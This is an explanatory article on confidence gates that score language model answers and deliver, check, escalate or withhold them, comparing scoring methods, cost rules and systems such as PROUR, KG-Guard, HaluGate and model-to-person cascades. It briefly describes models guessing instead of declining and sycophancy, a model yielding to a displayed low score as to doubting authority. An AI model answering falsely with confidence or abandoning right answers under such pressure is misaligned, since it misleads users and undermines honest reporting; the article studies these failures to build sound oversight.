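# Confidence gates for language model answers: checking, escalating or refusing with the score hidden from the model

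## How a confidence gate works

A confidence gate is a program that decides what happens to a language model's answer before a user receives it. A language model will produce a fluent answer to almost any question, whether or not it learned the relevant facts in training. The gate runs outside the model and compares a confidence score, a number meant to track how likely the answer is to be correct, with one or more thresholds. Depending on the result, the gate delivers the answer, sends it to an external check such as a search or a second model, escalates the question to a stronger model or a person, or withholds the answer.

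The developer of a gate also has to decide whether to keep the score within the gate or add it to the model's input, where it may change what the model writes next.

### Why answers need a gate

A gate would add little if models reliably declined whenever they lacked an answer. Some come close, but others hardly decline at all. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis revised in October 2026, reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. The rest are partial answers and refusals. A model that guesses every time has a rate of 100%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

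On the earlier version of the test, in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both OpenAI models run at maximum effort. The October revision dropped questions that had become too easy, so figures from the two versions are not strictly comparable, but this change is unlikely to explain a gap between 4% and 92%.

Choosing the model that guesses least can mean giving up some accuracy. In the October results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of questions right, but Gemini 4 Carbon beat it by 54 to 46 on the net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and counts refusals as zero. Training also fixes a model's readiness to decline at one level for all customers, although a wrong answer can do more harm in a pharmacy than in a trivia app. A gate lets the operator of each service set the balance between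 answering and declining.

### Where the scores come from

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program can read off the probabilities of the tokens that make up an answer and combine them into a score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean,

$$c = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n},$$

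where $p_t$ is the probability of the answer's $t$-th token given the text before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36, and the cube root of that is about 0.71. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long.

This score takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the probabilities. But it measures confidence in a particular string of words. If a model splits its probability between "the Netherlands" and "Holland", each gets a low score even when the two together have nearly all the probability. The score also changes with the text before the answer, even when the question and answer stay the same.

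Agreement among repeated samples gets around the wording problem, at a price. The program puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how far the answers match. Semantic entropy is a refined version. It groups the samples that mean the same thing, whatever their wording, and computes

$$H = -\sum_{C} p(C) \, \ln p(C),$$

where $p(C)$ is the probability that an answer falls in group $C$. Suppose that five samples answer a question about the capital of Australia, and that four of them amount to Canberra and one to Sydney. With simple counts for probabilities, the groups have 0.8 and 0.2, and $H$ comes to 0.50. Five matching answers would give 0, and five different ones 1.61. High entropy means low confidence, so this is an uncertainty score, and a gate reads it upside down.

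Samples from one model can also agree on a falsehood. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, notes that such agreement is not independent evidence. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that more sampling can reduce the variation between samples without removing a systematic error they share. A model that learned a popular misconception in training may well repeat it in five samples out of five and receive the top score.

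The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, which is called verbal confidence. Kim and Kang prompt the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. This method works with any model that accepts text, including commercial models that return only their output. However, the model generates the score as text, so it need not match the model's underlying probabilities.

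P(True) combines asking the model about an answer with measuring its probabilities. The program shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability that the model assigns to "true", so the model never has to write a number. Because the score comes from a judgement about the answer rather than from the answer's own tokens, it is less affected by competing wordings of the same answer.

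The last source of the score is the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce while it processes text. Researchers collect the activations for many answers that they have marked right or wrong, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's output on a new answer is the score. Vendors of closed models generally do not offer access to activations, so an outside operator can use this method only with a model that it runs itself.

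### Calibration and discrimination

A gate needs a score with both calibration and discrimination, and a score can have one without the other. A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

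If a model is right 78% of the time, a score that assigns 0.78 to every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to deliver. A score that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one ranks the answers perfectly, but a gate that treated those scores as probabilities of being correct would deliver them all.

The same thing can happen with real scores. When Kim and Kang read the token probabilities of the same answers after two different prompts, the average calibration error was almost the same (0.309 and 0.308), but AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Calibration error alone would not have shown that the first score barely separated right answers from wrong ones and the second did so fairly well.

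The gate uses the score's discrimination to rank answers, so that the ones it holds back are mostly wrong. It uses calibration to set the cutoff. For example, a rule that delivers an answer when the expected loss from an error is less than the loss from running a check requires the probability of an error, not just the answer's rank.

Discrimination is harder to repair than calibration. With a few hundred answers already marked right or wrong, an operator can measure how often answers with a raw score around 0.9 were right, and replace the score with that frequency. If higher raw scores always get higher corrected scores, the answers stay in the same order and AUROC doesn't change. This kind of correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same raw score.

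AUROC is therefore the first figure to look at when comparing sources of scores. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on 17 datasets with four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using the same generated answers for every method. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini marked the answers right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers, so some of the labels will be wrong. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models for one representative method for each kind of score.

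| Score | What the program needs | Question answering | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | Text of one reply | 0.62–0.68 | 0.50–0.69 |
| Agreement among samples (SelfCheckGPT) | Five extra answers | 0.60–0.73 | 0.67–0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | Five extra answers, with probabilities | 0.59–0.66 | 0.60–0.63 (two models) |
| Token probabilities (perplexity) | Probabilities from one answer | 0.67–0.76 | 0.66–0.83 |
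| P(True) | Probabilities from one follow-up question | 0.68–0.77 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Classifier on activations (SAPLMA) | Activations and labelled answers | 0.74–0.81 | 0.86–0.93 |

The classifier performs better, but Li and colleagues split each dataset into training and test parts, so they tested it on questions much like those it was trained on. A gate in service cannot count on that similarity. Access to activations also does not guarantee good performance, since CCS, another method that reads them, scored only 0.54 to 0.62 on the same question-answering sets.

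Verbal confidence is weak here, though Kim and Kang got an average of 0.70 from it with a different prompt and five other open models. Semantic entropy takes several times as much computation as plain token probabilities but does worse, possibly because five samples per question are too few. The task matters about as much as the method. On summaries, none of the 16 methods reached 0.70 with any of the four models.

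All of these are small open models, so the results give little evidence of how well any score would sort the answers of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. They suggest that an operator using a score on a model of modest size can expect it to rank answers clearly better than chance but still place many wrong answers above right ones.

### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose that a gate delivers every answer whose score is at least some threshold $\tau$ and withholds the others. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions for which the gate delivers an answer, and selective risk is the share of delivered answers that are wrong. For $N$ questions, with $s_i$ the score of answer $i$,

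$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge \tau\}}{N}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge \tau \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i : s_i \ge \tau\}}.$$

Neither means much alone. A gate can bring selective risk close to zero by delivering only a handful of near-certain answers.

The same pair of numbers describes a model that decides for itself when to decline, and a rough calculation from the October results gives very different numbers for two leading models. The calculation treats the net score as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong and ignores partial answers. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 90% of the questions and was wrong on 24% of those answers, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 63% and was wrong on 7%. A gate on Claude Fable 5.1 could in principle move both its figures any part of the way towards Gemini 4 Carbon's. How many correct answers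 it would lose for each error avoided depends on how well the gate's confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

An invented example makes the trade concrete. A model has answered 1,000 questions, and a well-calibrated score sorts the answers into four bands.

| Score | Answers | Wrong | Coverage if the gate delivers down to this band | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 25 | 50% | 5.0% |
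| 0.80 | 250 | 50 | 75% | 10.0% |
| 0.55 | 160 | 72 | 91% | 16.2% |
| 0.20 | 90 | 72 | 100% | 21.9% |

If the gate delivers only the top band, half the users get no answer, and one in twenty of the delivered answers is wrong. Adding the second band raises coverage to 75% and doubles the error rate. If the gate delivers everything, 219 answers are wrong. The score's AUROC is 0.83, higher than any method in the table above achieved on question answering, so the example is somewhat optimistic.

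The table alone doesn't determine which row to choose. Some operators start from a target, such as an error rate of at most 5%, and statistical methods can turn such a target into a threshold with a guarantee. The other approach is to assign a numerical value to each outcome.

### Chow's rule

The pricing approach goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked it out for machines that read printed characters and could reject the ones they found illegible. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, $L$ the cost of delivering a wrong answer, and $A$ the cost of the alternative, whatever that is. Delivering a right answer costs nothing. Then delivering has an expected cost of $L(1-p)$, and the gate should deliver when

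$$L(1-p) < A, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{A}{L}.$$

With a penalty of 10 for an error and 2.5 for a refusal, the gate delivers an answer when its confidence score is above 0.75. Choosing the action with the lowest expected penalty for each answer also gives the lowest expected total, because the total is a sum over separate answers. This no longer holds if the answers compete for something scarce, such as the hours of a single reviewer.

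The simple form assumes an alternative with a fixed cost. A check is different, because it misses some errors, and so its cost depends on $p$ as well. Say that a check costs $K$, corrects a fraction $f$ of wrong answers, and never spoils a right one. Its expected cost is the fee plus the errors that slip through, $K + L(1-f)(1-p)$. Delivering unchecked is cheaper when

$$L(1-p) < K + L(1-f)(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad 1-p < \frac{K}{fL}.$$

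A check that uses few resources is worth running even on fairly confident answers, but if it catches few errors, it must use very few resources to be worthwhile. Cai and colleagues describe a wider version of this decision, in which a controller for multi-step problems chooses at each step whether to commit, verify, branch, roll back or abstain, aiming to minimize expected loss.

### The example with costs

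This example assigns assumed costs to the outcomes in the four bands. A delivered error costs 10. A check costs 1 and fixes 80% of errors. Escalating to a person costs 2 and always gives the right answer. A refusal costs 2.5 because the user gets no answer. The expected cost per answer of each action is then:

| Score | Deliver | Check | Person | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 2.5 |
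| 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.55 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2 | 2.5 |

Delivering an answer is better than checking it when $1-p$ is below $1/(0.8 \times 10)$, or 0.125, so the gate delivers answers when $p$ is at least 0.875. Checking has an expected loss of $1 + 2(1-p)$, which is less than the loss of 2 from sending the answer to a person when $p$ is above 0.5. The gate therefore checks answers with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.875 and sends those with lower values to a person.

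The gate delivers the 500 answers in the top band without checking them, and their errors cost 250. Checking the next 250 costs 350, including the errors that the check misses, and checking the 160 after that costs 304. Sending the last 90 to a person costs 180. The total is 1,084. Delivering everything would cost 2,190, checking everything 1,438, and sending everything to a person 2,000.

Compared with delivering every answer unchecked, the gate saves 1,106 units, of which 956 come from the two lower bands, which hold a quarter of the answers. Compared with checking every answer, most of the saving comes from the top band, where 500 checks would cost more than the errors they prevent. The gate lets through about 49 errors, against about 44 if every answer were checked. It also sends 90 more cases to a person, but it needs 590 fewer checks, so its total cost is lower at these prices.

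Checking answers and escalating to a person also let more users get an answer. With both available, all 1,000 users get one, and about 4.9% of those answers are wrong. A gate that could only deliver or refuse would have to withhold half the answers to reach a similar error rate.

The plan never uses refusal, because handing the answer to a person costs less and the person is always right. Without a person, a check is worth its fee only at scores above 0.25, so the gate refuses the 90 answers in the bottom band and the total rises to 1,129. Refusal suits cases where the answer is probably wrong, a check probably wouldn't correct it, and no person is available to take over.

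The thresholds depend on these prices. If a delivered error costs 100, as it might in a hospital, answers in the three lower bands all go to a person, and in the top band, sending an answer to a person costs the same as checking it. If an error costs 1, no check is worth its fee, and the cheapest policy is to deliver every answer.

The example also shows how calibration and discrimination each affect the gate. Suppose the bands keep their order but lose their calibration, so that the four bands carry scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. AUROC is still 0.83, but a gate with the same thresholds now delivers the top three bands unchecked and checks only the bottom one. The total is 1,704, which is worse than ignoring the score and checking everything. Now suppose the score is calibrated but does not discriminate, so that every answer scores 0.781. The gate checks all 1,000 answers, for a total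 of 1,438. A calibrated score that cannot tell answers apart still leads to the best single policy for the whole batch, while an overconfident score that ranks answers well can lead to a worse result than ignoring the score. An operator who doubts a score's calibration should fix it before trusting any threshold computed from costs.

### Hidden and visible scores

The example uses a hidden score, which only the gate reads. The model writes an answer, a separate program computes the score, and the gate acts on it. The score never enters the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next words. A developer can also use a visible score by adding a line to the context, such as "estimated confidence in this answer: 0.55", and letting the model revise the answer, hedge it, search for more evidence or decline. The gate may read a visible score too.

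There is a reasonable case for showing the model its confidence score. A gate can only sort answers, but a model that sees a low score might improve its answer by rechecking its work, or by using a search tool on exactly the questions where searching helps. A score from an activation classifier or from repeated samples may also contain information that is missing from the model's text, and only the model could act on that information in detail.

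The argument against showing the model its score is that the score may change the answer without adding evidence about the question. A score of 0.55 on "Canberra" contains no information about Australia or which other city to consider. But language models are prone to sycophancy, which means yielding to signals from a user or apparent authority against their own better evidence, and a low score in the context looks much like an authority expressing doubt. A change in the answer caused by the displayed score rather than new evidence is a steering effect. In the 0.55 band, 88 of the 160 answers are right. If the display led the model to abandon all 160, it would lose those 88 right answers to remove 72 wrong ones, while the gate sends all 160 to a check that leaves the right ones alone. A high score could also do damage if it led the model to skip a search that would have caught some of the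 25 errors in the top band.

Showing the model its score can also make the score out of date. If the model changes its answer after seeing the score, the operator has to score the new answer. The old calibration may not apply to the new score either, because it was based on answers the model wrote without seeing a score.

The hypothesis is that hiding the score from the model avoids sycophancy and steering effects. This is partly true by construction, since a score that never enters the context cannot affect the answer. Experiments would need to show whether the effects of a visible score are large enough to matter, and whether showing it has benefits that would be lost by hiding it.

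A controlled experiment would keep the model, question and evidence fixed, vary only the confidence score shown to the model, and count how many right answers become wrong and how many wrong answers become right. Some of the scores would be random. If a random 0.2 changes answers as often as a real 0.2, the model is responding to the displayed number rather than to what the score measures. Even if showing real scores corrects more answers than it spoils, it would still have to work better than hiding the score from the model and using it in the gate to trigger a check.

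## Sending doubtful answers to an external check

A low confidence score can have several causes, which call for different checks. Suppose a customer asks an airline's software agent for "a later flight". It may be unclear whether the customer means later that day or later that week. Only the customer can answer that, so searching the booking system won't help. It may also be unclear whether the ticket allows changes, but the agent can look up the fare rules without taking up the customer's time.

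Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, describe a gate called PROUR that decides at each step of an agent's work whether to act, ask the user or verify a fact. They tested it mainly on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which one model plays the customer and the agent works with a company's tools and policies. They also classified 19,022 steps from earlier τ-bench runs by where the missing information could be found. In 89.1% of these steps, the agent could have looked it up or worked it out. In the other 10.9%, only the user could have supplied it.

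### Splitting the uncertainty in two

PROUR gets its scores from a second copy of the language model. The copy reads the conversation and proposes what the user might be trying to achieve, five times over, each time without seeing its other proposals. For each proposed goal it suggests four possible next actions. A program pools the distinct actions and has the model assign each a probability under each goal. The result is five probability distributions $p_1, \dots, p_5$ over the same list of actions, with an average $\bar p$. With $H$ for entropy, as in semantic entropy but over actions, the two scores are

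$$U_{\text{world}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} H(p_k), \qquad U_{\text{user}} = H(\bar p) - U_{\text{world}}.$$

Li and colleagues use "epistemic uncertainty" for the doubt that remains once the goal is fixed, and "aleatoric uncertainty" for how much the choice of action depends on which goal is right.

In the airline example, suppose that three of the five proposals interpret "later" as later today and put all their probability on searching today's flights. The other two interpret it as later this week and put all their probability on searching the whole week. No proposal is split between actions, so $U_{\text{world}}$ is 0. The average distribution is 0.6 to 0.4, and its entropy of 0.67 is all $U_{\text{user}}$. Now suppose that all five proposals interpret the request as a cancellation, but each splits evenly between cancelling and refusing because the fare class is unknown. Then $U_{\text{user}}$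 is 0 and $U_{\text{world}}$ is 0.69. A single uncertainty score would be almost the same in both cases, even though the agent should ask the customer what they mean in the first case and look up the fare class in the second.

If $U_{\text{user}}$ is above 0.25, the gate sends a question to the user. Otherwise, if $U_{\text{world}}$ is above 0.20, it sends a question to a separate verifier. If neither score is above its threshold, the agent acts. The gate checks $U_{\text{user}}$ first because the right thing to look up may depend on what the user wants. A small model writes the question in both cases. The verifier can read the company's data but not change it. It has to cite a tool result, a calculation or a line of policy, and otherwise replies "insufficient evidence".

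### Setting the thresholds

Li and colleagues set the two thresholds on 240 decision steps from retail tasks, which they used for neither training nor testing. GPT-5.5 labelled each step with the right choice and the researchers corrected the labels, which gave 60 steps for asking, 90 for verifying and 90 for acting. A program then tried every pair of thresholds between 0 and 0.8, in increments of 0.01, and kept the pair with the highest macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three options. An option's F1 score combines how often the gate was right when it picked that option with the share of cases needing that option in which the gate picked it. The best pair scored 0.71 on the retail steps and 0.74 on 240 new steps from airline tasks.

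An operator could instead describe the three options in a prompt and let the model choose. On the same airline steps, this approach scored 0.54. Both methods used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so the gap may be narrower for a model that follows such instructions better.

Choosing the right option more often did translate into more completed tasks, but the lead shrank on the way.

| Method | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average | Steps per task |
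|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Asking the user only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Verifying only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Model chooses from a prompt | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

A 20-point lead in choosing the option became a 2.4-point lead in tasks completed. On airline tasks, the last two rows differ by only two runs out of 150 (50 tasks, three runs each). PROUR again had the higher average on τ³-bench, a later version of the test with telecom tasks added, at 29.0% against 26.3%, though the prompted model did better on airline tasks. The evidence slightly favours thresholds over prompting.

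The wording of the question made a bigger difference. Li and colleagues trained the model that wrote the questions by rewarding it when the replies made the correct goal or next action more likely. The average fell from 28.2% to 22.5% when a model of the same size without this training wrote the questions, with the same gate and thresholds.

These scores also take a lot of compute, at 30 model calls per decision before any check is run. Limiting the gate to 16 decisions per task gave slightly better results than no limit (29.4% against 28.2%), perhaps because late checks mostly added clutter to the agent's history.

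### Why each model needs its own thresholds

Both scores come from one model's probabilities, and models differ in how concentrated their probabilities are. Li and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B with GLM-4-32B, another open model, as both the agent and the source of the scores. The same procedure then gave thresholds of 0.20 and 0.08. GLM-4-32B completed 33.3% of tasks with the thresholds set for Qwen3-8B and 37.0% with its own.

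Some of this improvement may come from checking more often rather than from choosing better moments to check. With the lower thresholds, questions to the user rose from 1.2 to 2.7 per task, verifications from 10.5 to 11.7, and total steps from about 31 to 35.

Changing only the acting agent was less of a problem. With the same thresholds, PROUR raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B from 25.2% to 40.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 37.1% to 48.2%. The thresholds seem to have to match the model that produces the scores, so an operator who upgrades that model will probably need to label a new set of steps.

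### What the acting model sees

The acting agent's prompt contains the company's policy and its tools, but not PROUR's scores or thresholds. (Some other agents that ask for clarification do keep their confidence in context.) After a check, the agent sees only the question and the reply. If the reply is that a basic-economy ticket can't be exchanged, and the agent drops its plan to exchange one, it does so because of a fact about the ticket.

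The agent can still learn a little about the hidden score from the check. If it finds a question about basic-economy exchanges in its history, it might infer that the point had been flagged as doubtful. A reply of "insufficient evidence" is worse because it conveys doubt without adding any fact. These effects are probably small compared with that of a useful reply's content, but Li and colleagues didn't measure them. They also didn't run a version in which the agent could read the scores, so PROUR is good evidence that a hidden score can direct checks usefully but doesn't show whether a visible one would have done worse.

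### A flag is a score with two values

*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) checks a language model's answers and sends back much less information than a fact. The language model receives a question with a small part of a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as a link labelled "capital" from Australia to Canberra. It picks one or more entities as its answer. A small neural network, trained for this check, then reads the question, the same part of the graph and the model's picks, and estimates the probability that each pick is wrong, without calling the language model again.

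They then used the network to prompt revisions. If it flags none of the answers to a question, the program keeps them all. If it flags any, the program shows the language model the question, the graph and its last reply again, with a new message that lists the names of the flagged answers but not the probabilities. This repeats until the network flags nothing, up to a maximum of five rounds.

Sawczyn and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions, WebQSP, CWQ and PUGG. WebQSP contains questions people typed into a search engine, CWQ makes such questions harder by adding conditions, and PUGG is in Polish. In the table below, F1 measures how well the model's list of answers overlaps with the correct list. The last row gives ranges because it is a rough estimate from the network's published precision, recall and accuracy, which aren't exactly consistent with each other.

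| | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 before and after revision | 59.5 → 72.5 | 57.2 → 71.7 | 53.1 → 67.2 |
| Exactly correct lists, before and after | 42.8% → 60.4% | 51.1% → 68.8% | 45.3% → 62.3% |
| Share of flags that were justified | 85% | 86% | 78% |
| Share of right answers flagged | 10–14% | 34–38% | 58–66% |

The gains are large, and most of them came in the first round. The average share of correct answers that the model found rose by 9.5 to 12.4 points. Sawczyn and colleagues give only net results, however, so it is unclear how many right answers the model gave up. The losses could be considerable, because on PUGG the network flagged most answers, apparently including more than half of the right ones.

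The loop also pushes the model to change its answers, even correct ones. If the network mistakenly flags a correct answer and the model repeats it unchanged, the network receives the same input and flags it again, so the model has to change something to end the loop early. Many questions reached the fifth round with an answer still flagged, and in some of those cases the model may have been right to keep its answer.

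Leaving the probabilities out of the message does not hide much. An answer on WebQSP had a 49% chance of being wrong before any flag and an 85% chance once flagged, so a flag gives the model about as much information as "estimated confidence: 0.15" would. The flag is the hidden score reduced to two values, above or below the threshold. A second flag in the next round reveals that the replacement also scored below it. Any message that a gate sends only when the score is low, such as a request to try again, reveals the same information, however neutral its wording.

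The message adds no fact about the question, so any change it causes is a steering effect, and here the net effect was good. This is evidence against a blanket rule of hiding everything from the model. However, some of the gain might have come from a second attempt alone. Sawczyn and colleagues did not try asking for a revision without naming any answer, or flagging answers at random, so it is unclear how much the flags contributed.

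A gate could use the same flags without showing them to the model. On WebQSP, deleting the flagged answers would raise the share of delivered answers that are right from 51% to about 83%. But it would also remove the 10–14% of right answers that the network flagged by mistake, and it would add no new right answers. The program could instead ask the question again in a fresh conversation, with more of the graph and no mention of the first attempt. The model would then have new evidence without learning that its first answer had been flagged.

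### Doubt about an answer and the value of a check

Both systems check where doubt is high, but the doubtful answers aren't always the ones that a check would improve. The clearest test comes from Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. A program has four candidate replies to each prompt, a language model judge scores them, and the program delivers the highest-scoring one. A better source of scores is available but expensive, so the operator can use it on only a quarter of the prompts. The obvious plan is to use it on the prompts where the judge's two highest scores are closest together.

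On 500 prompts, choosing which to check by the gap between scores gave an average quality of 0.800 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the 0.798 from choosing at random. Someone who knew in advance which prompts would benefit most from checking could have reached 0.836, so the gap captured about 5% of the attainable gain. Landesberg then asked the judge for a 95% interval around each score and checked the prompts with the widest intervals. This gave an average quality of 0.808 and captured 26% of the attainable gain.

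Landesberg splits the expected gain from a check into two factors:

$$\text{expected gain} = \Pr(\text{judge picks wrongly}) \times \text{average loss when it does}.$$

A confidence score can at best indicate how likely the judge is to pick the wrong reply, not how much better the right one is. If all four replies are about equally poor, the judge may well pick the wrong one, but an external check would improve the answer very little.

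The gap also failed for a simpler reason. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and its top two were tied on 99% of these prompts, so the gap could barely rank them. A finer scale might have done better, and the 5% shouldn't be taken as typical of confidence scores in general. The interval results are better evidence for the distinction. An interval's width was barely correlated with whether the judge was wrong (0.08), but moderately correlated with how much was lost when it was (0.34). The intervals were badly calibrated, containing the reference score 74% of the time instead of 95%, but they were still useful, mostly because they tracked how much was lost when the judge was wrong.

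For a gate on single answers, the same point follows from the cost rule for checks, under which a check saves $fL(1-p)$ on average. Here $f$, the fraction of wrong answers that the check corrects, can vary a great deal from one question to the next. An operator who treats it as a constant will always check the least confident answers first, even when a check is unlikely to correct them. Suppose the error cost is 10 and the checking fee is 1. One answer has a confidence of 0.5 but concerns a private conversation that no search engine covers. If it were wrong, a search would correct it one time in ten, so the check saves 0.5, which is less than its fee. Another answer has a confidence of 0.8 and gives a company's founding date, which a search would correct nine times in ten if it were wrong, so the check saves 1.8. The gate should check the more confident answer and either leave the other to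 a person or decline to give it.

KG-Guard is an extreme case of this. On CWQ, the part of the graph given to the model contained a correct answer for only 39.9% of the test questions. For the rest, any entity the model named was wrong and the network was right to flag it, but the revision loop kept returning to the same part of the graph, so the model could do no better than reply "unknown".

An operator can estimate $f$ from records of past checks, grouped by the kind of question. A cruder method is to decide first whether a check is possible at all. The vLLM project, which makes software for running language models, built its checking system HaluGate this way. A small classifier first determines whether the user's prompt calls for facts. A request for a poem skips the later stages. If the prompt calls for facts and the model has used a tool or retrieved a document, a second stage compares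 the answer word by word with the tool's output or the document to find suspect phrases. Another small model then drops the false alarms and labels the remaining phrases as contradicted or unsupported by that material.

vLLM measured its own system and reports that the first stage takes about 12 milliseconds. The whole process typically takes 76 milliseconds, and 99% of requests finish within 162. The comparison takes longer with more material, reaching about 365 milliseconds at 16,000 tokens. In vLLM's measurements, the word-by-word detector alone had an F1 of only 59%, so vLLM added the model that filters its flags.

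HaluGate marks a factual answer as unverified when it has no tool result or document to compare it with. By default, HaluGate puts its findings in the response headers, which the application reads but which are not passed to the language model. An operator can also choose to block the answer or insert a warning into the reply. If the application sends that reply back to the model as part of the conversation, the warning will be in the model's input on its next turn.

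## Escalating to a stronger model or a person

Many doubtful answers can't be checked against a document or database, but a stronger model or a person may know better. A cascade is a system that tries a cheap model first and calls a more expensive one only if the first answer gets a low score. FrugalGPT (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) was an early example. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes how FrugalGPT works. The system calls a fixed list of models in order. After each answer, a small classifier uses the question and the answer to estimate how reliable the answer is. The system delivers the first answer whose score passes the threshold for its step.

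*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Fanconi and van der Schaar, describes a cascade that can pass a question from a small model to a large one, and from either model to a human expert.

### A cascade that ends with a person

The small model reasons through a multiple-choice question and picks an option. The program then has a model judge that answer with a form of P(True). The raw score is the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

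To calibrate the raw score, the program fits a Bayesian logistic regression to about 100 answers already marked right or wrong. An ordinary regression would turn each raw score into a single probability of being right. The Bayesian version gives a range of plausible probabilities. Their average, $\Phi$, is the confidence score, and their standard deviation, $\Xi$, measures how far off that confidence might be. With $s$ for the small model and $\ell$ for the large one, the decision rule is

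$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{small model's answer} & \text{if } \Phi_s > \phi \text{ and } \Xi_s < \xi_s, \\ \text{large model's answer} & \text{if } \Phi_s \le \phi \text{ and } \Xi_\ell < \xi_\ell, \\ \text{a person's answer} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The thresholds start at $\phi = 0.5$ and $\xi_s = \xi_\ell = 0.05$. An answer from the small model with a confidence of 0.7, give or take 0.03, goes to the user. If the confidence is 0.7, give or take 0.08, the question goes straight to a person. If the confidence is 0.4, the large model answers the question from scratch, and the user gets that answer if $\Xi_\ell$ is below 0.05.

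This rule lacks a minimum for $\Phi_\ell$. If the program has good evidence that the large model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, $\Xi_\ell$ is small and the user gets the answer anyway. Chow's rule would send the case to a person. $\Xi$ also shrinks as the program collects more labelled answers, whether or not the models improve, so a fixed $\xi$ would gradually send fewer cases to people.

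The scores stay hidden from the models that answer. The large model's prompt contains the question and the options, but not the small model's choice or score. Moslem and Kelleher note that in machine translation, a program may instead pass a low-scoring draft to a stronger model for correction. The request itself reveals to that model that the draft scored badly, as with the flags in the previous section.

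### Learning the thresholds from referred cases

Fanconi and van der Schaar choose the thresholds to minimise a risk with three parts:

$$R = \Pr(\text{user gets a wrong answer}) + \lambda_c \, \mathbb{E}[\text{computing cost}] + \lambda_a \Pr(\text{question goes to a person}).$$

They set $\lambda_a$ to 0.1, so ten referrals are penalized as much as one error. Gradient descent, which improves a setting in small steps, can't work directly on a hard threshold because a small shift usually changes no decisions. They therefore replace each threshold with a smooth curve during learning, so that a case just below the threshold counts as partly escalated. Each referred case comes back with the person's answer, which shows whether the models were right. The program stores these cases and updates the thresholds in batches of ten.

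This feedback covers only the cases that reached a person. If the small model is confidently wrong, the user gets the answer and the program receives no record of the error. The thresholds can therefore adapt well to the doubtful cases while the error rate among the confident ones drifts unnoticed.

Fanconi and van der Schaar measured how much accuracy the cascade gained over the small model for each extra unit of computing cost, and compared this with the gain per unit from using the large model for everything. If the large model adds 30 points for an extra 3 cents and the cascade adds 20 points for an extra 1 cent, the cascade gains twice as much for each extra cent, and its result is +100%. A program that sent a random share of questions straight to the large model would get a result of zero.

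The tests were grade-school science questions (ARC-Easy and the harder ARC-Challenge), US medical board questions (MedQA) and Indian medical entrance questions (MedMCQA). In the table, the large model judges the small model's answers, and the margins are standard errors.

| Small → large model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B → 8B | +118% ± 16 | +38% ± 14 | about 0% ± 10 | −4% ± 9 |
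| Qwen 1.5B → 7B | +243% ± 36 | +89% ± 26 | +2% ± 16 | −10% ± 10 |
| Llama 3B → 8B | +77% ± 112 | −1% ± 84 | −34% ± 46 | −39% ± 20 |
| Qwen 3B → 7B | +314% ± 136 | +99% ± 76 | −24% ± 17 | −17% ± 17 |

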